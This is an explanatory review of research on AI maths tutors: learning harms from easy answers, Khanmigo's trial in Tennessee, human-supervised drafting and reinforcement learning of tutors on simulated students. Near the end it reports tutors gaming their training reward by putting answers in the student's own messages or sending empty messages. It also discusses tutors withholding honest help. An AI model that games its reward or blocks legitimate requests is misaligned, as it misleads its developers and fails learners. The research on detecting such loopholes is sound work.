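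Wrong answers can't explain the losses on fractions, so an assistant that is always right can still leave people worse at working alone. But correct solutions don't always have this effect. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested several kinds of maths help with 274 participants. People who received worked solutions from ChatGPT showed a learning gain of 17%, against 1.85% for people who got no help. A worked solution, unlike a bare answer, at least gives the learner steps to follow.

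In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used GPT-5 to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The two kinds of user had similar pretest scores, but they had chosen how to use the assistant. People who had access to GPT-5 but never used it solved 89%, well above the control group. Since they hadn't used it, they were probably more able or more motivated than the pretest could detect.

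### Making help cost something

If easy answers cause the damage, a small penalty for each request might reduce it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested this on 124 adults with logic puzzles that gave five clues for putting six objects in order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with or without help, then alone again. During the twenty minutes, two groups could click to reveal the correct position of one randomly chosen object, while a third group had no help. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and participants lost 0.1 points per click in one of the groups with help and 0.18 in the other.

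People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap, 6.7 times on average against 3.3 when it was expensive. Unaided skill, measured in correctly placed objects per minute, rose by 1.95 in the group without help, by 1.66 with expensive help and by 1.32 with cheap help. One would expect this order if help replaces practice, but the evidence is thin. Both the difference in requests and the gap between cheap help and no help are statistically significant only at the 10% level. All groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds a puzzle against 92 for the group without help.

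Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time on each puzzle that participants worked before first asking for help. Those who worked alone for a larger share improved more. The number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for starting ability. So somebody who thinks for two minutes and then asks may lose little by asking. Participants chose how long to wait, so the link between waiting and improvement is only a correlation, but developers can easily build in a wait. GPT Tutor did this by asking to see the student's work before helping.

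### Two trials in which AI helped

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned significantly more in less time with an AI tutor than in class. The class was a demanding comparison because its students solved problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. According to KQED, the tutor was told to keep its replies short, give away one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Unlike GPT Tutor, it did eventually reveal the answer. The Hechinger Report cautions that the trial had fewer than 200 students, all at Harvard, so the result may not apply widely.

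An ordinary chatbot can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. About half, chosen at random, could use AI and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The others could use Google and Wikipedia but no AI. All the students then took a test without any resources, and returned about a week later for another test and a second essay, again without AI.

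Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.21 higher a week later. The second result is less certain, because a difference that large would occur about 7% of the time if access had no effect. These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. Contractor and Reyes's July version reported a first gain of 0.27 and said that about 76% of it remained after a week, compared with 54% in the October version. The essay results changed more. Essays written with AI were hardly better than the control group's in the July version, but 0.34 standard deviations better in the October version. The test gains appear in both versions, but their exact size is uncertain.

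Some of the first gain may also come from cheating. More students in the AI group admitted to using forbidden resources during the first test, and excluding the students who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15. No students admitted to cheating on the second test, and the proctors didn't catch any.

These trials may have come out differently from the Turkish one partly because the students had different things left to learn. Harvard University (2024) reports that the researchers saw the advantage in using the tutor for a first substantial introduction to challenging material. The Middlebury students also knew little about their topics. A chatbot can give somebody who knows nothing about carbon capture the explanation they need. In Turkey, the teacher had just gone over the topic on the board. The students needed to practice next, but GPT Base did the practice problems for them.

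### Explanations, saved time and later tests

At Middlebury, too, results varied with what students asked for. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of AI users only worked with the model, mostly by asking it to explain things, while 9% only had it do the work for them. Most of the others did both. The 9% handed in first essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better. However, this group had only seven students, and they had chosen how to use the tool.

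Experiments that randomly assign some learners to be steered towards working with the AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the steered learners did better on later tests. These include the Turkish experiment, where GPT Tutor students scored 0.18 standard deviations above GPT Base students on the exam. In the other two, steering made no clear difference to learning. One of those compared plain ChatGPT with a tutor designed to guide students through the material. Instructions to withhold answers are evidently not enough to make a good tutor. Students also have to use the tutor, and pupils in Tennessee seldom used Khanmigo.

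What people do with the time AI saves them also matters. The Middlebury students had little else to do in the lab, so they spent a smaller share of the session writing and a larger share reading and searching. At home they could have stopped early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) suggests that many students do. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, who work for the publisher McGraw Hill, analysed 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require work on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable fall in grade 5. The study did not randomize access to ChatGPT, so other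 changes may have contributed.

Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on it as other students scored just as well. Students may therefore be able to get help from AI without lowering their exam scores, if they work for as long as they would have without it.

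The timing of the test can also affect the result. In Turkey, and in the experiments with fractions and logic puzzles, the test came very soon after people lost the AI's help. A test that early may exaggerate the harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and this effect could fade by the next day. An early test can also miss harm. The seven Middlebury students who had AI do the work scored 0.29 standard deviations above the control group on the first test and 0.24 below it a week later, though with so few students both differences could be due to chance.

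For a tutor, the later test matters more, because students usually need to remember material for weeks or months after learning it. The Turkish experiment lasted a semester, but each exam covered only the problems students had practised that day.

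## Khanmigo in Tennessee: a tutor that withheld answers and was little used

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and exercises. Khanmigo responds with hints and guiding questions instead of answers. The trial ran for two school years in Hamilton County, Tennessee, and measured progress with the district's regular maths tests.

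The trial covered 18 middle schools. In each, Oreopoulos and Low picked one or two of the three grades at random. Students in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their existing daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades continued their usual sessions, with small-group teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the schools, other practice software. Because the sessions already had staff, the programme added only the cost of the licence, about $15 per student per year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

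### Gains that practice alone could explain

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year than the control group. The difference was 0.02 in the first year, which could be due to chance, and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more.

These averages include students who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and so stopped using the programme. In the second year, students were in those sessions for about 61% of their time in the study. Scaling up the gain to allow for this gives 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of participation. The calculation assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some benefit.

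No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't isolate what the tutor added. Oreopoulos and Low therefore use an earlier study of Khan Academy practice without AI, which found an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour, and 0.0086 in classrooms that were especially efficient at turning practice into mastered skills. Students in the Tennessee programme averaged 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, practice alone would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, and the trial found 0.08.

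The earlier study found that weaker students gained less per hour. These students were all behind in maths, yet their gains were near the top of the range. Oreopoulos and Low credit the supervised sessions, but Khanmigo may have contributed.

They also found that students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not progress faster than others who had mastered the same number of skills. This is weak evidence against the tutor, because if Khanmigo works by helping students master skills, comparing students who have mastered equal numbers of them will hide its effect. Students' low use of Khanmigo is a stronger reason to doubt that it contributed much.

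### What students wrote to Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages from the second year to their exercise records. Counting clicks on suggested prompts, 96% of these students wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where she made a mistake. When students wrote after a mistake, they typically sent about three messages.

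| Kind of message | Share | Example, as paraphrased by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Low effort, including requests for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

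The short answers are hard to interpret, because a student who types "6 x 8" may be doing the minimum or just what Khanmigo asked. Even so, students rarely asked a mathematical question or explained a step.

A leakage test such as OpenAI's Tutor Jailbreak would not detect this problem, because it starts with a user who is already writing to the tutor. A tutor judged only by whether it withholds answers can therefore pass without helping anyone. Improving its replies would not help students who never see them, though some of those students will not need help because they have already noticed and corrected their own mistakes.

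Khan Academy's own main measure, "next-item correctness", is more demanding. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) defines it as how often students who have used Khanmigo get the next problem in the exercise right without asking it again. A refusal that teaches nothing won't raise that figure. Khan Academy separately monitors how often Khanmigo gives away an answer before the student has tried, so that no change makes this worse.

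Between October 2025 and April 2026, it ran about 20 product tests. In one, giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers raised correctness on the next question by 3.4%. In another, the program that checks the maths behind Khanmigo's replies was changed to check only the student's work, without solving the rest of the problem, which halved the number of times Khanmigo gave the answer away.

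Next-item correctness still covers only students who used the tutor, so a developer also needs to know how often students work with it after making a mistake. A tutor can also withhold too much from students who ask for help. Pisan tests for this in his programming tutor, where a second model reviews the exchanges. To pass, the reviewing model may require changes in at most 5% of the turns in which a student honestly asks for help, and it may not block any of them outright. Pisan considers blocking honest requests a more harmful error than letting some help through.

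### Why students did not ask

Oreopoulos and Low think the main cause is a general reluctance to seek help. Asking takes effort now, the benefit comes later, and struggling students are the least likely to ask unprompted. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, offers a similar explanation in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He says that if he sat at the back of a classroom and waited for students to come to him, some would but most wouldn't.

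Other students have also spent little time with an AI tutor. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* describes a Stanford study of a reading tutor in two school districts. Children working alone averaged about two minutes a week with it in one district and five in the other, and having a human helper added only one to four minutes. The children who logged on were more likely to be doing well already. The researchers don't know why the others didn't log on, but teachers may have given them something else to do.

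Students may also dislike a tutor that won't tell them the answer. Barshay (2026) gives this reading in her headline, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. One student in the Tennessee records demanded the answer because she had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), an interview study with computer science students, those who discussed quizzes opposed limits on answers, and two said they would switch to another model if theirs refused. Students in Turkey, however, liked GPT Tutor, which also withheld solutions, though they had a graded exam later that day.

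A poor interface could also explain the low use. For most of the trial, students had to click an icon to open Khanmigo. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made it open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, whether or not they had made a mistake. The extra click was therefore probably not the main obstacle, although this was a before-and-after comparison and something else could have masked an effect. Opening the chat window automatically is also a modest change, and the result doesn't show whether students would respond to a tutor that takes them through a particular error.

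Finally, students may not know what to ask. Khan Academy's leaders have said that many struggle to put a question into words. But Khanmigo's suggested prompts let students ask for help without writing anything, and most students still didn't message it after most of their mistakes. Difficulty writing the first question therefore can't fully explain the low use, though students may struggle to put their thoughts into words later in the conversation, when Khanmigo asks how they got their answers.

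The data are therefore evidence against the extra click as the reason for low use, and weaker evidence against trouble with the opening question. They can't distinguish help avoidance from dislike of a tutor that withholds answers, because every student in the programme had the same tutor. A trial could do this by giving some students a version that shows a worked solution on request. If those students ignored the tutor as often as the others did, withholding answers would not be the reason.

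### Khan Academy's reading and its redesign

In Khan, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the founder emphasises the 0.14 figure and argues that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the benefit. He rightly points out that most control schools used other software, which made the comparison demanding. But he wrongly describes 0.14 as the result for students who stayed in the remedial programme all year. Oreopoulos and Low kept all students in the comparison and scaled up the result. Students left the sessions because they had improved, so a comparison of those who stayed would have left out many of the students the programme had helped.

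The 0.14 figure also covers the whole programme, so it is not evidence that the tutor itself helped. Khan accepts that students seldom used Khanmigo. He blames barriers to seeking help and an interface that relied on students to act first, and sees no sign that the tutor was incapable.

Khan Academy had already begun redesigning Khanmigo. According to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, it piloted the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts in 2025–26 and planned to release it to all partner districts in summer 2026. Khanmigo now appears during practice when a student is stuck or makes a mistake. Khan Academy has also relaxed its rule against giving answers. Before a student submits an answer, Khanmigo encourages her to try and offers gentle hints. After a wrong answer, it can be more direct, and may take her through the work and explain what went wrong.

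The charge of paternalism is weaker here because a school has assigned the work and students can still ignore the more assertive tutor, as Khan makes clear in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer asks why the tutor has to be pushed on students more and more if it is so valuable. One answer is that people put off plenty of things that are good for them. But Khan Academy's account of the pilots relies on comments from staff and students, with no control group, so it can't show that the more assertive version teaches students more.

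### Students who game a tutor

If a tutor gives more direct help after a mistake, students have a reason to make mistakes on purpose. A student who wants the solution can type a wrong number and wait for the explanation. Researchers call this sort of behaviour "gaming the system". *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) describes its two usual forms as systematic guessing and hint abuse, in which students use guesses or hints to finish a task without learning the material.

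Students commonly gamed learning software long before chatbots. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 94% of students gamed a system and another in which 72% of help-seeking was unproductive. It also analyses 500 conversations between students and AI systems in university courses. When the AI was optional, 59% of the semester's interactions fell in a single exam week. Students often pasted assignment questions word for word into AI that was part of the course.

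Kobler and colleagues also measure how far students resist a tutor's guidance. Their score is

(demands for the answer + ½ × hints ignored) ÷ hints given.

If a tutor gives ten hints and the student responds to two by demanding the answer and ignores four, she scores (2 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. A developer could use this score to find students who write often but do little of the thinking.

### Help built into practice after a mistake

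*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor that offered help without waiting for students to ask, together with a rule that made gaming less rewarding. More than 6,000 middle-school students in the same Tennessee district spent one class period in March 2026 on NUMI, a maths platform, and took a short test about a week later.

All the students had videos, exercises and worked solutions, and the platform randomly gave half of them an AI tutor as well. The tutor went through the solution step by step after a student's first mistake and after some later ones. FutureEd's *From the Field* shows it working with a student on 8¼ ÷ 3¾. The solution converts the mixed numbers to 33/4 and 15/4, then multiplies 33/4 by 4/15 to get 11/5, and the student can pick a step to go over in more detail.

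The platform also randomly assigned half the students to a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on, so a student who clicked through an explanation without reading it would still face new problems. Under this rule, after a mistake, students with AI got the next problem right 8.5 percentage points more often than students without it. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. These figures are not a clean randomized comparison, because the AI also affected which students made mistakes and when.

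The test a week later is better evidence, and the difference it showed was modest. Among students under the mastery rule, 40% of those with AI correctly answered the question on their first exercise, against 37% of those without. If the AI had no effect, a difference that large would occur about 6.5% of the time. The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that the students with AI weren't just better at tests. Without the mastery rule, the AI made no clear difference.

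The rule alone did little for learning. Among students without AI, it raised the share who got three right in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but their scores a week later were no better. Some may have guessed until they got three in a row.

The NUMI results make it more plausible that Khanmigo was little used partly because it waited for students to start. Under the mastery rule, 42% of students with AI typed at least one substantive message about maths in a single class period. But the tutor started many of the exchanges, so the experiment doesn't show that students wanted its help, or that they would put up with it every day for a year. The result also may not hold for older students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts a promising study of middle-schoolers with one in which an AI assistant lowered college students' engagement and grades.

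### Human tutors who stay in charge

A human tutor can notice that a student has had enough questions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a 2025 trial at five UK secondary schools that put experienced teachers between the AI and the student. LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching, and Eedi is an online maths platform. Some of the 165 students, aged 13 to 15, got only pre-written hints after a mistake. For the others, the platform opened a chat with a tutor whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong, so they did not have to ask for help.

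In some of these chats, chosen at random, the human tutor worked alone. In the rest, LearnLM drafted each message under instructions not to reveal the answer, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced the draft. LearnLM was therefore a collaborator for the tutor, who was responsible for every message the student received.

The tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most one or two characters changed, and found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Students got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time after a chat drafted by LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human alone and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 12.4 for LearnLM's drafts over a human alone. The trial can't show how LearnLM would do unsupervised.

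The edits show that an AI tutor that withholds answers can misjudge a student's patience even when its maths is right. The most common reason for an edit, accounting for 44.3% of them, was to adjust the pace so that the student didn't become exasperated. One tutor described LearnLM asking students to dig deeper into an answer they had already got right, when they just wanted to move on. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem. An unsupervised AI tutor has to judge for itself when to stop asking questions, and a rule against revealing answers doesn't help it decide.

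Tutor CoPilot leaves even more to the human tutor, who decides which of its suggested replies to use during a live session. Oreopoulos and Low report that it raised students' mastery of topics by four percentage points in a randomized trial, with the largest gains among students of the least experienced tutors. Oreopoulos and colleagues note that tutors who had it asked more guiding questions and were less likely to give answers away. The UK tutors, by contrast, often stopped the AI from questioning students too much.

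Both designs still need a paid tutor in every session, and Khanmigo does not. AI drafts may let one tutor help more students at once, and 82% of the UK tutors chose this as LearnLM's most useful feature. The trial was not set up to measure how many more students each tutor could help.

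## Training tutors by reinforcement learning on simulated students

Developers can tell a tutor in its instructions when to ask another question and when to explain, but they can't foresee every turn of a conversation. They can also train the tutor by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how much its students improve.

Training a tutor by reinforcement learning takes tens of thousands of conversations, and no school would let a model that still teaches badly practise on its pupils at that scale. Researchers therefore use a simulated student, a second language model that plays the learner. They then have to define what counts as learning for a language model, and a tutor trained on a poor definition can score well without teaching.

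### Retesting the student on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a method that later work calls TutorRL. The student was another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used 10,000 maths problems that the student could solve on its own between 1% and 60% of the time, so that a tutor had room to help. Training on each problem goes like this:

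1. The student offers an attempt, or the tutor speaks first and asks for one. Chance decides which.
2. The two models converse for up to 16 turns.
3. The student tries the same problem again several times, with the whole conversation in front of it.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and decides whether the tutor gave the answer away and whether its help was good teaching.
5. A program combines these results into one score. It does this for eight conversations about the same problem, then adjusts the tutor to make what it wrote in the better ones more likely.

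The score, or reward, is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

Here r_sol is the share of the student's new attempts that are correct. The judge gives several verdicts on each conversation, and r_ped is 1 if all of them are favourable and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the penalty λ (lambda). A conversation therefore scores r_sol if r_ped is 1, and r_sol − λ if r_ped is 0.

Averaged over many conversations, the reward is the solve rate minus λ times the share of conversations the judge rejects. Suppose one tutor states the answer, so the student gets every attempt right but the judge rejects every conversation, while a more patient tutor brings the student to 60% with no rejections. With λ = 0, the first tutor scores higher, 1 to 0.6. With λ = 0.5, its score drops to 0.5 and the patient tutor scores higher. At that setting, reducing rejections by ten percentage points raises the reward as much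 as adding five points to the solve rate.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
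| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor raised the solve rate most but gave the solution away in nine out of ten conversations, despite instructions not to. With the largest penalty, it gave the solution away in about one in twenty, and the student improved by 15 points less. The middle rows don't follow a consistent trend (λ = 1.25 beats λ = 1.0 on both measures), so small differences between rows probably mean little.

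Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching. But a student that repeats an answer it read in the conversation has learned nothing, so some of the 36.2 points are just copying. The small gain from LearnLM, Google's teaching model, may mean that it withholds too much, as the researchers suggest, but the test can't show how its students would have done on a different problem. The researchers say that a delayed test on new material would be the real measure of learning, and that nobody has tried their tutors on real students.

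They also tried a simpler method, training the model to imitate conversations the judge had accepted. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of hard maths problems, fell from 75.4% to 66.0%. Two versions trained by reinforcement learning scored 73.6% and 76.8%. A tutor has to be able to check a student's algebra, so this drop in accuracy is a good reason to use the more complicated method.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

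In TutorRL, the reward for solving conflicts with the penalty for leaking, and how well the tutor teaches depends on the balance between them. In October 2026, Macina and colleagues tried to remove this conflict with EDUARDO, a training method that changes the test.

After the conversation, the student gets a transfer test, a new problem that needs the method just taught. In one pair, the tutored problem says that *m* is a root of *x*² − 2*x* − 7 = 0 and asks for *m*² − 2*m* + 1. The equation makes *m*² − 2*m* equal to 7, so the answer is 8. The test problem says that *r* is a root of *x*² − 5*x* − 4 = 0 and asks for *r*² − 5*r* + 10. The same method gives 14, so remembering the first answer does not help. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote the test problems, and the researchers kept each one only if the model reached the stated answer when it solved the problem again from scratch. The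 dataset has 8,671 pairs.

During the test, a program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)", so the student can read only what it wrote itself. Training never changes the simulated student, so that text is its only memory and all it has "learned".

The conversation must also pass two checks by another language model, one that everything the tutor says is correct and one that the tutor doesn't give away the solution. A tutor fails the second check if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, or if it sets out the steps so that only arithmetic remains, even if it phrases them as questions. The tutor in OpenAI's example, which factored *x*² + 2*x* + 1 for the student and asked her to finish, would probably fail.

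If the student improves, the reward starts from the normalized gain:

gain = (p_post − p_pre) ÷ (1 − p_pre)

The student attempts the new problem 16 times before any tutoring and 16 times after it, and p_pre and p_post are the shares it gets right. The denominator, 1 − p_pre, is the student's room for improvement. A student that solves 4 of 16 before and 10 of 16 after has a gain of (0.625 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.5. A student that goes from 12 to 14 has the same gain, (0.875 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Dividing by the room for improvement stops the tutor from earning most of its reward on problems where the student starts low. If the student gets worse, the program uses the plain difference, p_post − p_pre, so falling from 4 to 2 gives −0.125.

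A positive gain shrinks when messages exceed the allowance of 150 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). If every message were twice that long, the 0.5 would fall to 0.25. A conversation that fails either gate scores −0.2, however much the student improved, whereas in TutorRL a large enough rise in the solve rate could make up for a leak.

Macina and colleagues used the same settings for models with 4 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A typical run covers about 25,600 conversations and takes 10 to 12 hours, whereas the trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee took two school years. This difference in time explains much of the appeal of simulated students.

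### Why the tutor kept telling

The new test alone did not stop the tutor from stating answers, even if stated answers don't help on it. When Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version without the gates, it handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% when the gates were included.

The student's gain was almost the same, 0.23 without the gates and 0.25 with them. Telling the student the answer no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either. A language model starts with a strong tendency to give answers, and reinforcement learning creates no pressure to change a tendency that doesn't affect the reward.

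The simulated student did about as well on the new problem whether it had worked out the old answer or copied it. But in the experiments on fractions with GPT-5, people who had an assistant that gave answers did worse once it was gone. So the simulation leaves out the harm that a tutor is supposed to avoid. The rule against telling students the answer came from the researchers' knowledge of human learners, and they had to add it by hand.

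The comparison is limited because Macina and colleagues trained each variant only once and only at the smallest size. They also removed the other parts of the test one at a time. Retesting on the original problem gave 47% handovers, and leaving the tutor's words visible gave 13%. The 13% figure is weak evidence, because more than a quarter of that version's messages reached the student empty after the model used up its allowance on private reasoning.

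The gates also do not completely stop tutors from giving away solutions. The 27-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training, while its student's gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The largest change was in a 14-billion-parameter model, which gave away the solution in 98% of conversations before training and 32% after.

During development, some tutors found ways around the test. One trick was to give the student the answer to repeat, which put it in the student's own messages, where the program didn't hide it. Another was to send empty messages and get credit for whatever the student worked out alone. The researchers read conversations to catch such tricks, and a tutor that dictates answers now fails a gate. Other loopholes may remain, since the judge is itself a language model. IH-Challenge avoided this risk by using only tasks that a short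 program can mark, but nobody has a short program that can tell whether a hint gives away too much.

### Independent work disappears

Macina and colleagues sorted the tutors' messages into 13 kinds and compared the 27-billion-parameter model before and after training. Explanations fell from 18.5% of messages to 3.9%, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%, as expected given the gates. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although no part of the reward is explicitly for such requests. Only the student's own words are carried into the test, so the tutor gets more reward by having the student write out its reasoning. This result is encouraging because teachers make the same request, though for better reasons.

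Training also reduced the share of messages that set the student independent work to zero. Good tutors withdraw their help as a student improves, which teachers call fading. The junior analyst's tutor does this when it gives her a new pair of ledgers to reconcile alone. Fading helps students over several problems, but each of EDUARDO's conversations covers one problem and ends with the test, so the reward never reflects that benefit.

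This is a serious omission for a tutor, whose role is to prepare the student to work independently later. EDUARDO improves on TutorRL by testing the student alone, but the test is a single problem, given right after a conversation in which the tutor chose every question. The analyst will have to decide on her own what to compare first across forty suppliers. If the tutor never steps back, she gets no practice at this, and the sessions give neither her nor the tutor evidence of whether she can do it.

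A school can partly make up for this by having the platform set the unaided problems and leaving the model to help with the others, as NUMI's mastery rule did. Developers could also train on conversations that run through several problems and end with a later test. That would cost more, and it would still not reward a tutor for making knowledge last, because the simulated student works from notes and doesn't forget what is in them, however many problems it has done since.

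### Can a language model stand in for a student?

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated students with real ones by having models write the pupil's next message in online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils. When the real pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1, with instructions adapted from TutorRL's, made the same mistake only 2% of the time, mostly because it tended to answer correctly. Small models trained on real chats matched the mistake 5% to 8% of the time. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how that pupil behaved in the conversation, it did so only 19% of the time. A perfect score is impossible because nobody can predict every mistake a pupil makes, but these figures are very low.

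They apply only partly to TutorRL and EDUARDO, whose student is a much weaker model. EDUARDO's researchers didn't ask the student to act confused, so its errors are real failures to solve the problem, though they are still a language model's errors. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated student doesn't reproduce a child's limited working memory, feelings or typical misconceptions. A tutor could become expert at correcting Llama's mistakes without getting better at correcting a 15-year-old's. The simulated student also always replies, unlike the pupils in Tennessee who ignored Khanmigo.

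*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a more ambitious attempt from Microsoft Research, built a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths students. One person's records are too few to train a model on, so the team first trained a small model on the pooled records of many other learners and then specialized it on the individual's own.

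They scored the simulators on fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well the simulator reproduces what the learner did, such as the next chess move. Responsiveness is how often it changes a wrong response to the right one after reading a tutor's guidance. In chess, StudentSim predicted 51.5% of the players' actual moves and corrected itself 91% of the time, while GPT-5.4, told to play the same person, scored 23% and 72%. In maths, StudentSim was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in fidelity (64% against 61%) and far ahead in responsiveness (92% against 71%).

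Unlike the fidelity score, which compares the simulator with a real person, the responsiveness score compares it with the correct answer. Real learners misread hints, ignore them, or follow them to a different mistake. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance after the fact, so there is no record of how the actual learners would have responded to it. A simulator that corrects itself 91% of the time may be easier to teach than the person it imitates. Yang and colleagues chose this score because a tutor can't learn which guidance is better from a simulator that ignores it. But a tutor also can't learn which hints real people find useless if the simulator follows nearly all guidance.

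To test whether the simulator could train a tutor, Yang and colleagues had a chess tutor comment on real players' bad moves. The simulator read each comment and chose a new move, a chess engine scored the improvement, and the tutor learned from the score. Eight competitive players then rated comments from three tutors without knowing which tutor wrote which comment, giving 74 sets of ratings.

| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
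|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

StudentSim's tutor scored highest on accuracy, fit and quality of guidance. But its reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 version lacked: one penalized comments that misdescribed the board, and the other scored whether a comment followed the intended teaching style. The biggest gains were in accuracy and fit, where those parts would help. Quality of guidance, which neither part targeted directly, improved by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues reply that both parts require access to the simulator's internal workings, so a closed model like GPT-5.4 couldn't have supplied them. That makes StudentSim useful for building rewards, but it doesn't show that a more faithful simulated student produced the better tutor.

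The raters also judged comments, and nobody checked whether reading them made players better at chess. Yang and colleagues leave learners' retention and forgetting to future work.

### What tutoring benchmarks score

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that lets developers compare models. It tests whether a model can solve maths problems, find a student's mistake and write a good next message. A scoring model trained on pairs of better and worse teacher replies rates the messages, and it gives higher scores to questions and hints than to stated answers. A tutor's "win rate" is how often its reply scores higher than a human teacher's.

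The scores measure something other than mathematical skill. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized in maths, solved similar shares of the problems (90% and 88%), but GPT-4o won half of its comparisons with teachers, while Qwen2.5-Math won 6%. However, the scores don't include any student's results. The benchmark's makers suggest using it to decide which models are worth studying with people, which seems about right.

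EDUARDO's results show that a model can have a high win rate without tutoring well. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model handed over the solution in 98% of conversations, yet it had a 70% win rate against human teachers on one set of dialogues. Both figures are possible because the win rate is based on a single reply in the middle of a conversation, while the model can hand over the solution at any turn.

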